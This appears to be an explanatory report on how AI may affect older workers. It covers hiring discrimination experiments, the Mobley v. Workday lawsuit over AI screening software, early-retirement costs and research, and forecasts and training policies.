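A low re-employment rate doesn't prove discrimination, because older jobseekers may be pickier or live in places with fewer openings. Experiments with invented applicants avoid these differences. For *Is It Harder for Older Workers to Find Jobs?*, Neumark, Burn and Button (2019) sent more than 40,000 applications for over 13,000 advertised jobs in 12 American cities. The applications for each job were similar except for the applicant's age, and the researchers counted how many led to a call or message from the employer.

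| Applicants and job | Callback rate, aged 29–31 | Callback rate, aged 64–66 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women, administrative work | 14.4% | 7.6% |
| Women, retail sales | 28.7% | 18.4% |
| Men, retail sales | 20.9% | 14.7% |

The evidence was less consistent for men applying to be security guards or janitors. The experiment also left out well-paid professional jobs, where decades of experience might count for more. The gap was widest in administrative work, which AI can do more of than any other job in the experiment.

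Suppose one callback in ten leads to a job, and an applicant for administrative work sends five applications a week. The younger woman would need about 69 applications, or 14 weeks, on average to find a job. The older one would need about 132, or 26 weeks, by which time unemployment benefits have run out in most states. Ruth stopped applying after about three months, which is nearly as long as the younger woman's average search but only about half as long as the older woman's.

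In AARP's summer 2026 survey, 67% of people aged 50 and over said it would be difficult to find a job if they were looking today, and 31% said it would be very difficult. Of those expecting difficulty, 35% (a little under a quarter of all respondents) gave age discrimination as the main reason, and 23% gave health or disability.

These expectations can affect workers' decisions before they apply for other jobs. A 60-year-old who thinks no one else will hire her has more reason to accept a retirement offer, and less reason to quit over AI unless she can afford to stop working for good. However, only 25% of older workers in the survey were worried about losing their job within a year.

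### The lawsuit against Workday

Software now does some of the sorting that recruiters used to do. The main court test of whether it also disadvantages older applicants is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells recruitment software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, alleging that its AI-based system for recommending applicants discriminated by race, age and disability. Four more plaintiffs over 40 joined the case, saying they had applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and had almost always been rejected (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Derek Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, 2025).

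In that order, dated 16 May 2025, the court gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over across the country to join the age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the standard for this approval a "low bar". The court accepted that Mobley had plausibly alleged a common policy of using Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen people. It didn't decide whether the system treats older people worse.

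According to HR Dive, a trade news site, Workday then argued in January 2026 that the federal age-discrimination law allows employees, but not job applicants, to bring "disparate impact" claims. These claims challenge a practice that looks neutral but harms one group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. Two federal appeals courts have agreed with Workday's reading, but Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss the claims. Heather Bussing, who writes about employment law, concluded in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that the order of 6 March changed little. A later ruling also let claims under California law proceed, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

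More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up this group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider class actions, which could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's main arguments:

- employers, not Workday, decide whom to reject, and each one chooses which features to switch on;
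- for most of the 15,000, nothing shows that the AI features ever scored them;
- the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data that Workday handed over doesn't include it;
- applicants describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

The last argument, as Bot Mutiny describes it, rests on the plaintiffs' own accounts, and people who sue over rejections will have had many of them everywhere. The argument would be strong if it rested on rejection rates instead. The central question remains open because, without the missing age data, neither side can show how the software treats a 60-year-old compared with a 30-year-old. A convincing test would compare callback rates by age at the same employers before and after they switched the features on.

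The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, rejected applicants could still sue individually, but few could afford to. If Workday loses, the plaintiffs would still have to prove discrimination.

### How often job loss ends a career early

*Retiring Earlier Than Planned* (Munnell, Rutledge and Sanzenbacher, 2019) measures how much job loss matters compared with other reasons for stopping work early. It follows 3,941 people in the Health and Retirement Study who were working at about age 58 and had said when they planned to stop. About 37% had fully retired at least a year before their planned date. Those who intended to work until 66 or later were the most likely to stop early, and 55% of them did.

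The researchers then estimated how various events changed the chance of retiring early, and combined this with how common each event was:

| Event | Change in the chance of retiring early | Share of people affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Losing a job and not finding another | +27.6 points | 8.3% |
| Losing a job and finding another | −6.6 points | 4.3% |
| Changing employer voluntarily | −6.8 points | 8.1% |
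| A parent moving in | +12.1 points | 1.4% |
| A spouse retiring | +4.2 points | 19.7% |
| Each new health condition | +2.2 points | 39.9% (at least one) |

Losing a job without finding another had by far the largest effect on the people it happened to, but poor health mattered more overall because it is so common. The share retiring early would have been 4.8 percentage points lower if everyone had made their plans in perfect health and stayed healthy, and 2.3 points lower (27.6 × 8.3%) if no one had lost a job without finding another. Large gains or losses in wealth had no significant effect, which counts against the stock market as an explanation for early retirement.

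The 27.6-point figure probably overstates the effect of layoffs. The group that didn't find another job includes people who never looked, such as someone who loses a job at 61 and happily decides to retire. Similarly, the negative figure for those who found work partly reflects their desire to keep working.

Even if the estimate is correct, AI would have to cause a great many layoffs to change the overall rate of early retirement much. If the share of older workers who lose a job and don't find another rose by a fifth, from 8.3% to 10%, the share retiring early would rise only from 37% to about 37.5%. The effect on the people who lost those jobs would still be large.

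All the events together explain only about a quarter of early retirements. Munnell and colleagues suggest that some of the other early retirees were drawn to leisure. Some may also have left because their jobs had changed for the worse, which the study didn't measure. The data end in 2012, so they can't show whether AI has had an effect, but many of the unexplained retirements could be those of people who no longer liked their work.

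### What it costs to stop at 62

The worker in the earlier Social Security example would get $1,400 a month by claiming at 62, $2,000 at 67 or $2,480 at 70. Which choice pays most depends on how long the worker lives:

| Total received by age | Claim at 62 | Claim at 67 | Claim at 70 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75 | $218,400 | $192,000 | $148,800 |
| 80 | $302,400 | $312,000 | $297,600 |
| 85 | $386,400 | $432,000 | $446,400 |
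| 90 | $470,400 | $552,000 | $595,200 |

*In today's money, ignoring interest and tax.*

By 67, the person who claimed at 62 has already received $84,000. The person who waited until 67 gets $600 a month more and catches up at 78 years and 8 months. Waiting from 67 to 70 pays off at age 82 and a half. Claiming early is therefore sensible for someone in poor health, but a person who lives to 90 loses a lot of money by doing it.

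The pension is the smaller part of the cost of stopping work early. Suppose a worker earning $73,320 has $400,000 saved at 62, adds 10% of salary a year while working, and needs $45,000 a year after stopping. The savings grow by 3% a year after inflation.

| Choice | Savings at 67 | Monthly pension from 67 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work until 67, then claim | $503,000 | $2,000 |
| Stop at 62 and claim at once | $314,000 | $1,400 |
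| Stop at 62 and claim at 67 | $225,000 | $2,000 |

A worker who retires at 62 and claims Social Security immediately has $189,000 less at 67 than if they had kept working until then, and gets a smaller benefit for life. Less than $39,000 of that gap is money the worker would have saved from those extra years of work. The rest is what the worker spent during five more years of retirement, which someone who wanted to retire early might consider worthwhile.

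The last two rows also show that early retirement is more expensive for people who are short of money. Living on savings until 67 uses $89,000 more but adds $7,200 a year for life, protected against inflation. A worker who loses a job at 62 with little saved has to claim at once.

The last row is slightly too generous, because Social Security bases the pension on a worker's 35 best-paid years. For someone with a pension of about this size, another year at $73,320 adds roughly $56 a month if it replaces a year without earnings, and about $25 if it replaces a year at $40,000. People with gaps in their careers, such as parents who stayed at home, therefore lose more by stopping early.

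### Health insurance before 65

Someone who stops working at 62 needs three years of other health insurance before Medicare starts at 65. Federal law lets most people who leave a company with at least 20 employees stay on its health plan for up to 18 months, but they usually have to pay the whole premium, including the part the employer used to cover.

After that, many buy their own policies under the Affordable Care Act. Insurers can charge a 64-year-old up to three times as much as a 21-year-old, and the full price of a mid-range plan for a 60-year-old is roughly $16,000 a year in 2026. Tax credits reduce this for people with modest incomes, but Congress let a more generous version expire at the end of 2025. The *December Jobs Report* from NELP, a workers' rights advocacy group, cites research projecting that the higher costs will leave millions of people with too little insurance or none.

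Under the rules for 2026, a single person qualifies for a credit only with an income of no more than $62,600, four times the federal poverty line. Below that limit, the most anyone pays for the benchmark plan is 9.96% of income. Above it, there is no help at all:

| Yearly income | Yearly premium at 60 | Five years, if prices and rules stay the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $50,000 | $4,980 | $24,900 |
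| $65,000 | about $16,000 | about $80,000 |

An extra $15,000 of income therefore raises premiums by about $11,000. People who plan their retirement can often stay below the income limit by choosing which savings to draw on each year. A sudden layoff makes that harder. If the editor loses her job at the end of April with 39 weeks' severance pay, her $24,440 in wages and $54,990 in severance put her over the limit for a credit that year, even though she no longer has a salary.

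### Going back to work

In AARP's summer 2026 survey, 6% of retirees said they had gone back to work in the previous six months, about the same as in the two earlier waves. Of those who returned, 48% did so mainly because they needed the money, compared with 18% who were bored or wanted to stay active. Only 116 people in the sample had returned, so the 48% could easily be off by 9 points in either direction.

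Returning to work can repair some of the financial damage. But in 2026, people who draw Social Security before full retirement age have $1 in benefits withheld for every $2 they earn above $24,480. Someone who claimed $1,400 a month at 62 and then took a job paying $40,000 a year would have $7,760 of the year's $16,800 withheld. Social Security later raises the monthly benefit to make up for the months it withheld, so the rule mostly delays the money. But many people think the rule is a tax on working, and some may turn down jobs because of it.

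### Does leaving work early harm the mind?

In May 2026, Fortune advised readers to "avoid retiring early" in an article headlined *Economists have found an answer to slowing cognitive decline*. The research it reported, *Does Employment Slow Cognitive Decline?* (Kouchekinia, Neumark and Bruckner, 2026), is mostly about people who lost work because local jobs disappeared, rather than people who chose to retire.

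People whose memory is failing may leave work for that reason, so simply comparing retirees with workers of the same age would be misleading. To find changes in employment unrelated to anyone's health, the researchers looked at which industries each local area depended on at the start and how those industries later grew or shrank nationally. If a town made cars and car manufacturing declined nationally, they predicted a fall in local employment. They checked whether older people in places with worse predicted employment did worse on cognitive tests in the Health and Retirement Study between 1996 and 2018.

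In one study, employment slowed cognitive decline, at least among men aged 51–64. The share of men with a job falls by 18 percentage points between the ages of 51 and 61. *Increasing Employment in Pre-Retirement Years Slows Cognitive Decline*, a column about the study, calculates that halving this fall would raise men's average cognitive test score by a tenth of a standard deviation. The average man's score declines by about that much over those ten years.

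The method is careful, but the result is suspiciously large. If 9 more men in every 100 had jobs and the average score for all 100 rose by 0.1 standard deviations, those nine would have to score about 1.1 standard deviations higher on average. That is about eleven times the normal decline over the decade, and it is hard to believe a job alone could make that much difference. A shrinking local economy can also harm people who keep their jobs, through lower pay, worse services or anxiety, and the estimated effect of lost employment would include that harm.

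The predictions also worked poorly for women and for men over 64, so the study can't establish whether they are affected in the same way. The Fortune article warns about Generation X, but its oldest members were only 53 in 2018, when the study's data end. An earlier study by Angelo Lorenti and colleagues, described in Newswise's *Postponed retirement slows cognitive decline*, did find that working until 67 slowed cognitive decline in both men and women, whatever their education or occupation.

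Kouchekinia and colleagues say they can't tell which aspects of work, or of losing it, affect the mind. A retiree who studies Spanish, as Luke Michel does, might keep much of the benefit of work if it comes from mental effort and company. If the harm comes from the shock of losing a job, someone who left by choice might avoid it.

### Leaving by choice and being forced out

Some people are better off after retiring early. In *The Causal Effect of Retirement on Mortality*, Bloemen, Hochguertel and Zweerink (2017) studied Dutch civil servants who were temporarily allowed to retire earlier than they had expected. Among men, retiring early because of this offer lowered the chance of dying within five years by 2.6 percentage points. The offer came with a secure income, and Dutch retirees don't lose their health insurance, so an American who quits at 60 may not benefit as much.

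Most American retirees think they retired at the right time. In AARP's summer 2026 survey, 71% said so and 24% said they had retired too early, compared with 68% and 28% in the previous wave. In EBRI's survey, nearly half of retirees had left work earlier than planned. Unless the two samples differ a lot, many of the people who retired earlier than planned must have decided afterwards that the timing was fine. People tend to accept decisions they can't reverse, so some of the 71% may have felt differently in their first year of retirement.

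Hills (2026) disputes that the manner of leaving matters, arguing in *The AI jobs crisis is a retirement crisis arriving decades early* that retirement, layoffs and automation all harm people through the same loss of identity. Hills, a former president of the Washington Post, cites a Swedish study in which people who had judged themselves by their success at work were more likely to show signs of depression once they retired. That is a good reason to expect some voluntary retirees to struggle, especially those who had successful careers. But people who choose to retire can plan for this by delaying the decision or cutting down gradually, options that people who are laid off suddenly don't have.

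Averaging people who choose early retirement with those forced into it can therefore hide what happens to both groups. Suppose 75 of every 100 early retirees leave by choice and rate their lives 1 point higher on a ten-point scale, while the other 25 are forced out and rate theirs 3 points lower. The average change is zero, so a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that early retirement makes no difference. If layoffs then raised the forced group to 50 in 100, the average would fall to −1, and retirement itself would seem to have become harmful.

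The share of retirees who chose to stop working is uncertain. About half say they did, according to Rogelberg, but as the Microsoft retirement offers showed, someone who leaves for fear of a layoff might give either answer. People who were forced out also need different help from those who chose to leave. A 62-year-old whose employer has replaced her with software needs a job, or an income and health insurance until 65. Jennifer Kerns, who could afford to leave GitHub and wanted to, needed neither. AARP could show how much the groups differ by reporting the share who retired "too early" separately for people who lost a job and people who left one.

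## Forecasts and training studies: could AI lengthen careers?

AI could keep some older people at work longer by raising their pay or taking over the dull parts of their jobs. Computers seem to have done this for people who learned to use them, since these people retired later than those who didn't. Whether AI will do the same depends largely on which jobs older people hold and whether they learn to use it in time.

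### Jobs where AI assists more than it replaces

In *AI and the Future of Work in an Aging Economy*, Pizzinelli and Tavares (2025), economists at the International Monetary Fund, argue that AI could lengthen careers. They combine an exposure score with one for "complementarity", which estimates how likely AI is to assist a worker rather than replace one. The complementarity score is based on features of a job that make people reluctant to leave it to a machine, such as face-to-face contact, unstructured decisions and serious consequences if something goes wrong.

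Legal assistants, lawyers and judges have similar exposure scores because they all search for information and work with complicated documents. Their complementarity scores differ a lot because a law firm might let AI do an assistant's routine work unsupervised, but few clients would let AI run their case, and even fewer would let it decide the outcome.

Pizzinelli and Tavares find that, among people with similar education, workers aged 55 and over are more likely than younger ones to hold jobs that are both highly exposed to AI and highly complementary to it, meaning that they score above the median on each measure. Many graduates begin in office jobs that AI could take over and move into positions with more responsibility as they age. *A potential boost from AI in ageing societies*, an OECD paper that uses an international survey of adult skills, similarly finds that exposure to automation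 is highest among younger workers and falls quickly with age.

The jobs that AI is likely to assist also pay more, need less physical effort and more often allow work from home. Older workers value flexibility and lighter physical work, and several studies link these conditions to later retirement. But the same jobs are more stressful, and high pay can either delay or hasten retirement, since it rewards another year of work but also makes it easier to afford to stop.

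Older workers' advantage shrinks once education is taken into account. Among women, 57% of those aged 25–34 have a college degree, compared with 47% of those aged 55–69. Graduates are much more likely to hold the jobs that AI assists.

A larger problem is that employers may not need all the workers AI assists. A law firm whose lawyers get faster needs fewer of them unless demand for its work grows. The complementarity score also depends on what people are willing to let a machine do, which may change as AI improves.

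Researchers could test this idea with Sanzenbacher's data. His exposure score doesn't distinguish lawyers from legal assistants by how replaceable they are. If Pizzinelli and Tavares are right, the increase in exits he found after ChatGPT's launch should come mainly from jobs with low complementarity, and exits from jobs with high complementarity should have risen less or fallen.

### Why older workers are also more vulnerable

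Older workers lose their jobs less often than younger ones, but they take longer to find another. Pizzinelli and Tavares use CPS data from 2010 to 2019 to calculate the share of unemployed men who found work each month. Among graduates, it was about 27% for those aged 21–34 and 18% for those aged 55–69, which implies average searches of 3.7 and 5.6 months. Older men were also less likely to change employer, occupation or industry, so they would find it harder to move from a shrinking field to a growing one.

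AI could therefore lengthen the careers of most older workers in a profession and still end some careers abruptly. A 60-year-old manager may enjoy working with AI, but if the company cuts the job, the manager faces a long search for another and may retire before finding one.

People now in their forties may have the most to lose from AI. Pizzinelli and Tavares follow men born between 1935 and 1944, who were about 36 to 45 in 1980. Over the next 20 years, the share of these workers in manufacturing fell by more than 7 percentage points, while the share in lower-paid industries rose by about 9 points. Men born between 1955 and 1964 mostly moved into better-paid industries, because they could change direction before building a career in a factory. If AI follows the same pattern, a 62-year-old may retire before the worst of the disruption, while a 42-year-old reaches retirement after two decades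 of lower pay. The younger worker might then have to work longer, and that longer career would hardly be a benefit of AI.

### What forecasters expect

According to AARP, economists have described a scenario in which AI extends older people's careers over the next 25 years by making remote work easier, though they also expect a "significant" increase in departures in the short term. AARP's account is based on *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at the Chicago Fed, the University of Pennsylvania, Stanford, Virginia, Yale and other institutions. Forecasters estimated labor force participation among all adults, and some mentioned older workers when explaining their answers, but the survey contains no numerical forecast for older people.

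Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Only about 3% of the experts they contacted completed it, so those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

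The forecasters considered three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of the jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. On average, the economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%.

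| Economists' median forecast of participation, all adults | 2030 | 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow AI progress | 61.5% | 59.2% |
| Moderate AI progress | 60.7% | 57.0% |
| Rapid AI progress | 59.3% | 55.0% |
| Overall forecast | 61.0% | 58.3% |

*The rate in January 2025 was 62.6%.*

Participation falls even in the slow scenario, mainly because the population is ageing, so the difference between the slow and rapid scenarios is a better guide to AI's effect. In 2030 that difference is 2.2 percentage points, or about 6 million people. People aged 55 and over make up roughly 23% of the labour force. If they accounted for the same share of the difference, about 1.4 million fewer of them would be working or looking for work, which would lower their participation rate by around 1.4 points. That would be several times the largest effect that could exist today without showing up in the national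 statistics. But this calculation assumes that AI affects all ages equally, which the payroll data on young workers make doubtful.

The economists expected unemployment to reach only 6% in 2050 under rapid progress, compared with 5% under slow progress. Given the participation forecasts, more than nine-tenths of the lost employment would be people not looking for work. Older people who lose a job already leave the labour force more often than younger ones, so they could be a large part of that group.

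Some forecasters gave reasons to expect longer careers. One economist wrote that AI could keep more older people and women in the labour market by making flexible work possible, but thought population ageing would outweigh this. A few others suggested people might have to retire later if AI greatly extended their lives. But other forecasters expected AI to make people rich enough to prefer leisure.

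The forecasts are also very uncertain. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' answers for rapid AI progress, the 10th to 90th percentile range for 2050 was about 45% to 65%. The top of that range is above today's rate, so the economists did not rule out longer careers even with very capable AI.

Opinions about AI progress may have changed since then. In a related survey in February 2026, the median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, twice the median in the main survey, although the two groups of economists were different.

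### Does checking AI's work favour experience?

Hailey D'Elia of the Urban Institute argued to AARP that employers have a reason to keep their experts if AI makes mistakes that only an expert would notice. Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, told Scheid that "the premium on experience is going to go up". He calls what experienced staff offer "contextual intelligence", the knowledge of customers and of a field that lets someone recognize when an AI's answer makes no sense.

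Suppose AI drafts 100 reports for a company, and five contain a serious error that costs $2,000 if nobody catches it. A junior employee catches two of the five and a senior one catches four, so having the senior employee check the reports saves $4,000 more than having the junior one do it. If better AI reduces the errors to one in 100 reports, the same difference in skill is worth only $800. The company would need to produce five times as many reports for experience to be worth as much as before.

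Experience is also different from age. A 40-year-old accountant with 15 years in the job may be as good at spotting errors as a 62-year-old with 37 years. If so, Fuller's argument gives a company a reason to keep the 40-year-old rather than hire a graduate, but no special reason to keep the 62-year-old.

Payroll records give the argument some support. Employment in the most exposed jobs has held up much better among workers over 50 than among those in their early twenties. Employers may value experience more, or they may find it easier to stop hiring than to dismiss people. Rising pay for experienced staff would be better evidence, but Bank of America's Aditya Bhave told Scheid that the shortage of older workers had not yet pushed up wages in general.

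A well-known workplace study offers contrary evidence. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 customer support agents while their company introduced an AI assistant. The agents resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average. Newer and less skilled agents improved the most, while the most experienced became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. The assistant's suggestions drew on conversations handled by the best agents, so beginners could use some of what those agents had learned.

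This is good evidence that AI can reduce the value of experience, at least in work where the same problems come up repeatedly. It is weaker evidence about lawyers or engineers near retirement, because many of the agents were classed as experienced after less than a year. The study compared workers by experience and skill, and it doesn't show how a 60-year-old would do. Researchers could test Fuller's claim more directly by giving professionals AI-written work with planted errors and comparing how many they catch by age and years in the field.

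Employers may let older workers go even if their experience is valuable. Thomas Simons, chief US economist at the investment bank Jefferies, wrote in a note quoted by Scheid that businesses may benefit immediately from having fewer highly paid older workers and feel the loss of their skills only over time. A manager trying to meet this year's budget could offer retirement packages to people the company will need in three years.

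### Few older workers have had AI training

In AARP's 2025 survey of older workers, 10% had taken AI training at work, up from 7% in 2024. Each survey included about 920 people, so the rise is only slightly larger than chance could explain. In both years, nearly half were interested in such training (48% in 2024 and 47% in 2025).

This gap suggests that many older workers would accept training if their employers offered it. But some of the 47% who said yes in the survey might not give up their evenings for a course. In the same survey, 16% used AI at work to at least some extent, so many of them must have learned without formal training from their employer.

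Company programmes rarely focus on older staff. The European Union requires businesses that use AI to make sure their employees understand it, and publishes examples of how companies do this. Pizzinelli and Tavares found that only two companies in the collection explicitly mentioned senior professionals or older generations as of June 2025.

"AI literacy" means knowing what AI can do, using it in one's own job and recognising its mistakes. Most workers need only this, not the skills to build AI systems. The difference matters near retirement because a short course can pay for itself within months, while learning to build AI models rarely could.

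### Would the training proposals pay off near retirement?

The Urban Institute, in a report commissioned by AARP, recommends that governments, employers and training providers do more to help older workers learn AI. BenefitsPRO, a trade publication on employee benefits, summarises its main proposals:

- continued investment in older workers' digital, AI and information skills;
- more training from employers, with practice on real tasks;
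- paid time to experiment with AI tools.

To change the decision of someone close to retirement, a proposal must lower the cost of learning, raise the gain from it or lengthen the time the person expects to stay. In the earlier example, an editor who spends 260 unpaid hours learning AI, at a cost of $9,100, needs to work three more years to benefit from a 5% raise.

General courses in digital skills could lower the cost of training, especially if they are free and short. Their effect on pay is less certain. Urban Institute researchers found it unclear which AI skills employers want from applicants, so an older jobseeker could complete a course and still lack the skill a particular employer needs.

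Training on real tasks can cost less and bring a larger gain. If half of the editor's 260 hours covered features that editors never use, a course designed for newsrooms would take 130 hours and cost $4,550. The editor would then need to stay for two years instead of three. Such training also lets the employer show someone who sees no use for AI what it could do in the job.

Paid practice time has the largest effect on the worker's decision, because she gives up little of her own time or pay to learn. An editor who learns during working hours on full pay gains from even a small raise, however soon she plans to retire. But the employer now pays for that time and may prefer to train someone younger. A company that offers paid time to everyone avoids choosing by age, although managers can still discourage older staff from using it.

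A subsidy could lower the employer's cost. Karger and colleagues asked their forecasters about a policy that would let employees in industries at high risk of automation spend up to half their working hours on retraining, at 90% of their usual pay, and give the employer a tax credit for half of those wages. If learning AI qualified, the editor would lose only $910 in pay over the 260 hours and recover it within about three months. The employer would pay her $8,190 and get half of it back. It would then need her to stay for two years, instead of three if it paid the full $9,100 itself.

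The same policy would give unemployed people from those industries up to $25,000 a year for courses, for a total of two years' full-time study. That might suit a 45-year-old, but a person who loses a job at 62 and studies for two years has little time left to use the new skills. About 72% of the economists supported the policy, and their median forecast was that it would raise participation among all adults by half a percentage point, or around 1.3 million people, in 2030. The forecast is an opinion about a policy that nobody has tried.

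None of the Urban Institute's three main proposals directly lengthens the time a worker expects to stay, though learning AI could make staying more attractive. Adding part-time work before retirement would make training worthwhile only if it persuaded people to work more hours in total. An editor who works half-time for four years instead of full-time for two earns the raise on the same number of hours, so the gain is no larger. She would have to stay half-time for five years to earn back the $9,100, or six at the 3% discount rate used earlier.

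Remote work could help someone with a long commute or a health problem keep working. The report also describes AI as a way to automate dangerous physical tasks, which could keep people in jobs that would otherwise injure them. These changes may extend careers even among workers who never take a course in AI.

### Does training keep older workers employed?

No published trial appears to have tested whether AI training keeps older workers in their jobs or how much it raises their use of AI. AARP surveys how many people have had training but doesn't follow them afterwards. The best evidence on training comes from research on earlier technology, including a finding that technological change kept people at work longer in jobs with frequent training.

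Comparing workers who took a course with those who didn't would exaggerate the benefit of training, because people who plan to keep working are more likely to sign up. To test the effect fairly, researchers would offer paid training to a randomly chosen half of the older staff at several large employers and later record who was still working.

Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose 12 in 100 older workers normally stop working each year, and training reduces this to 10. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference after one year, researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group. If they followed everyone for three years and the effect lasted, about 1,400 in each group would be enough. A company the size of Microsoft could run this trial on its own staff and also learn whether paid training costs less than replacing the people who leave.

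The evidence is better for helping people after they lose a job. Karger and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hyman, Kovak and Leive of wage insurance, which pays part of the difference when someone accepts a new job at lower pay. The US programme they studied, for workers displaced by foreign trade, shortened unemployment by almost four months on average and raised total earnings by more than $18,000, and the government recovered its costs. Workers became eligible at 50, so the researchers could compare people just above and just below that age.

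Both editors in the earlier examples used to earn $73,320 and can now get a job at $58,656. Wage insurance that paid half the difference would bring their income in that job to $65,988 while the payments lasted. The editor who would work for $50,000 would take the job anyway, and the one who wants at least $70,000 would still retire. The insurance would change the decision of someone who would work for $65,000 but not for $58,656.

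More generous unemployment benefits could have the opposite effect. Another policy in Karger and colleagues' survey combines wage insurance with benefits worth 75% of previous pay for up to 18 months, and recipients in approved training wouldn't have to look for work. A person laid off at 63 and a half could enrol in a course, collect the benefits until Medicare begins at 65, and then retire, much as older Finns used the unemployment tunnel. Pizzinelli and Tavares, in *Artificial Intelligence and Older Workers*, recommend hiring incentives and help finding jobs as well as income support. An employer willing to hire a 63-year-old would probably help them more than another course would.
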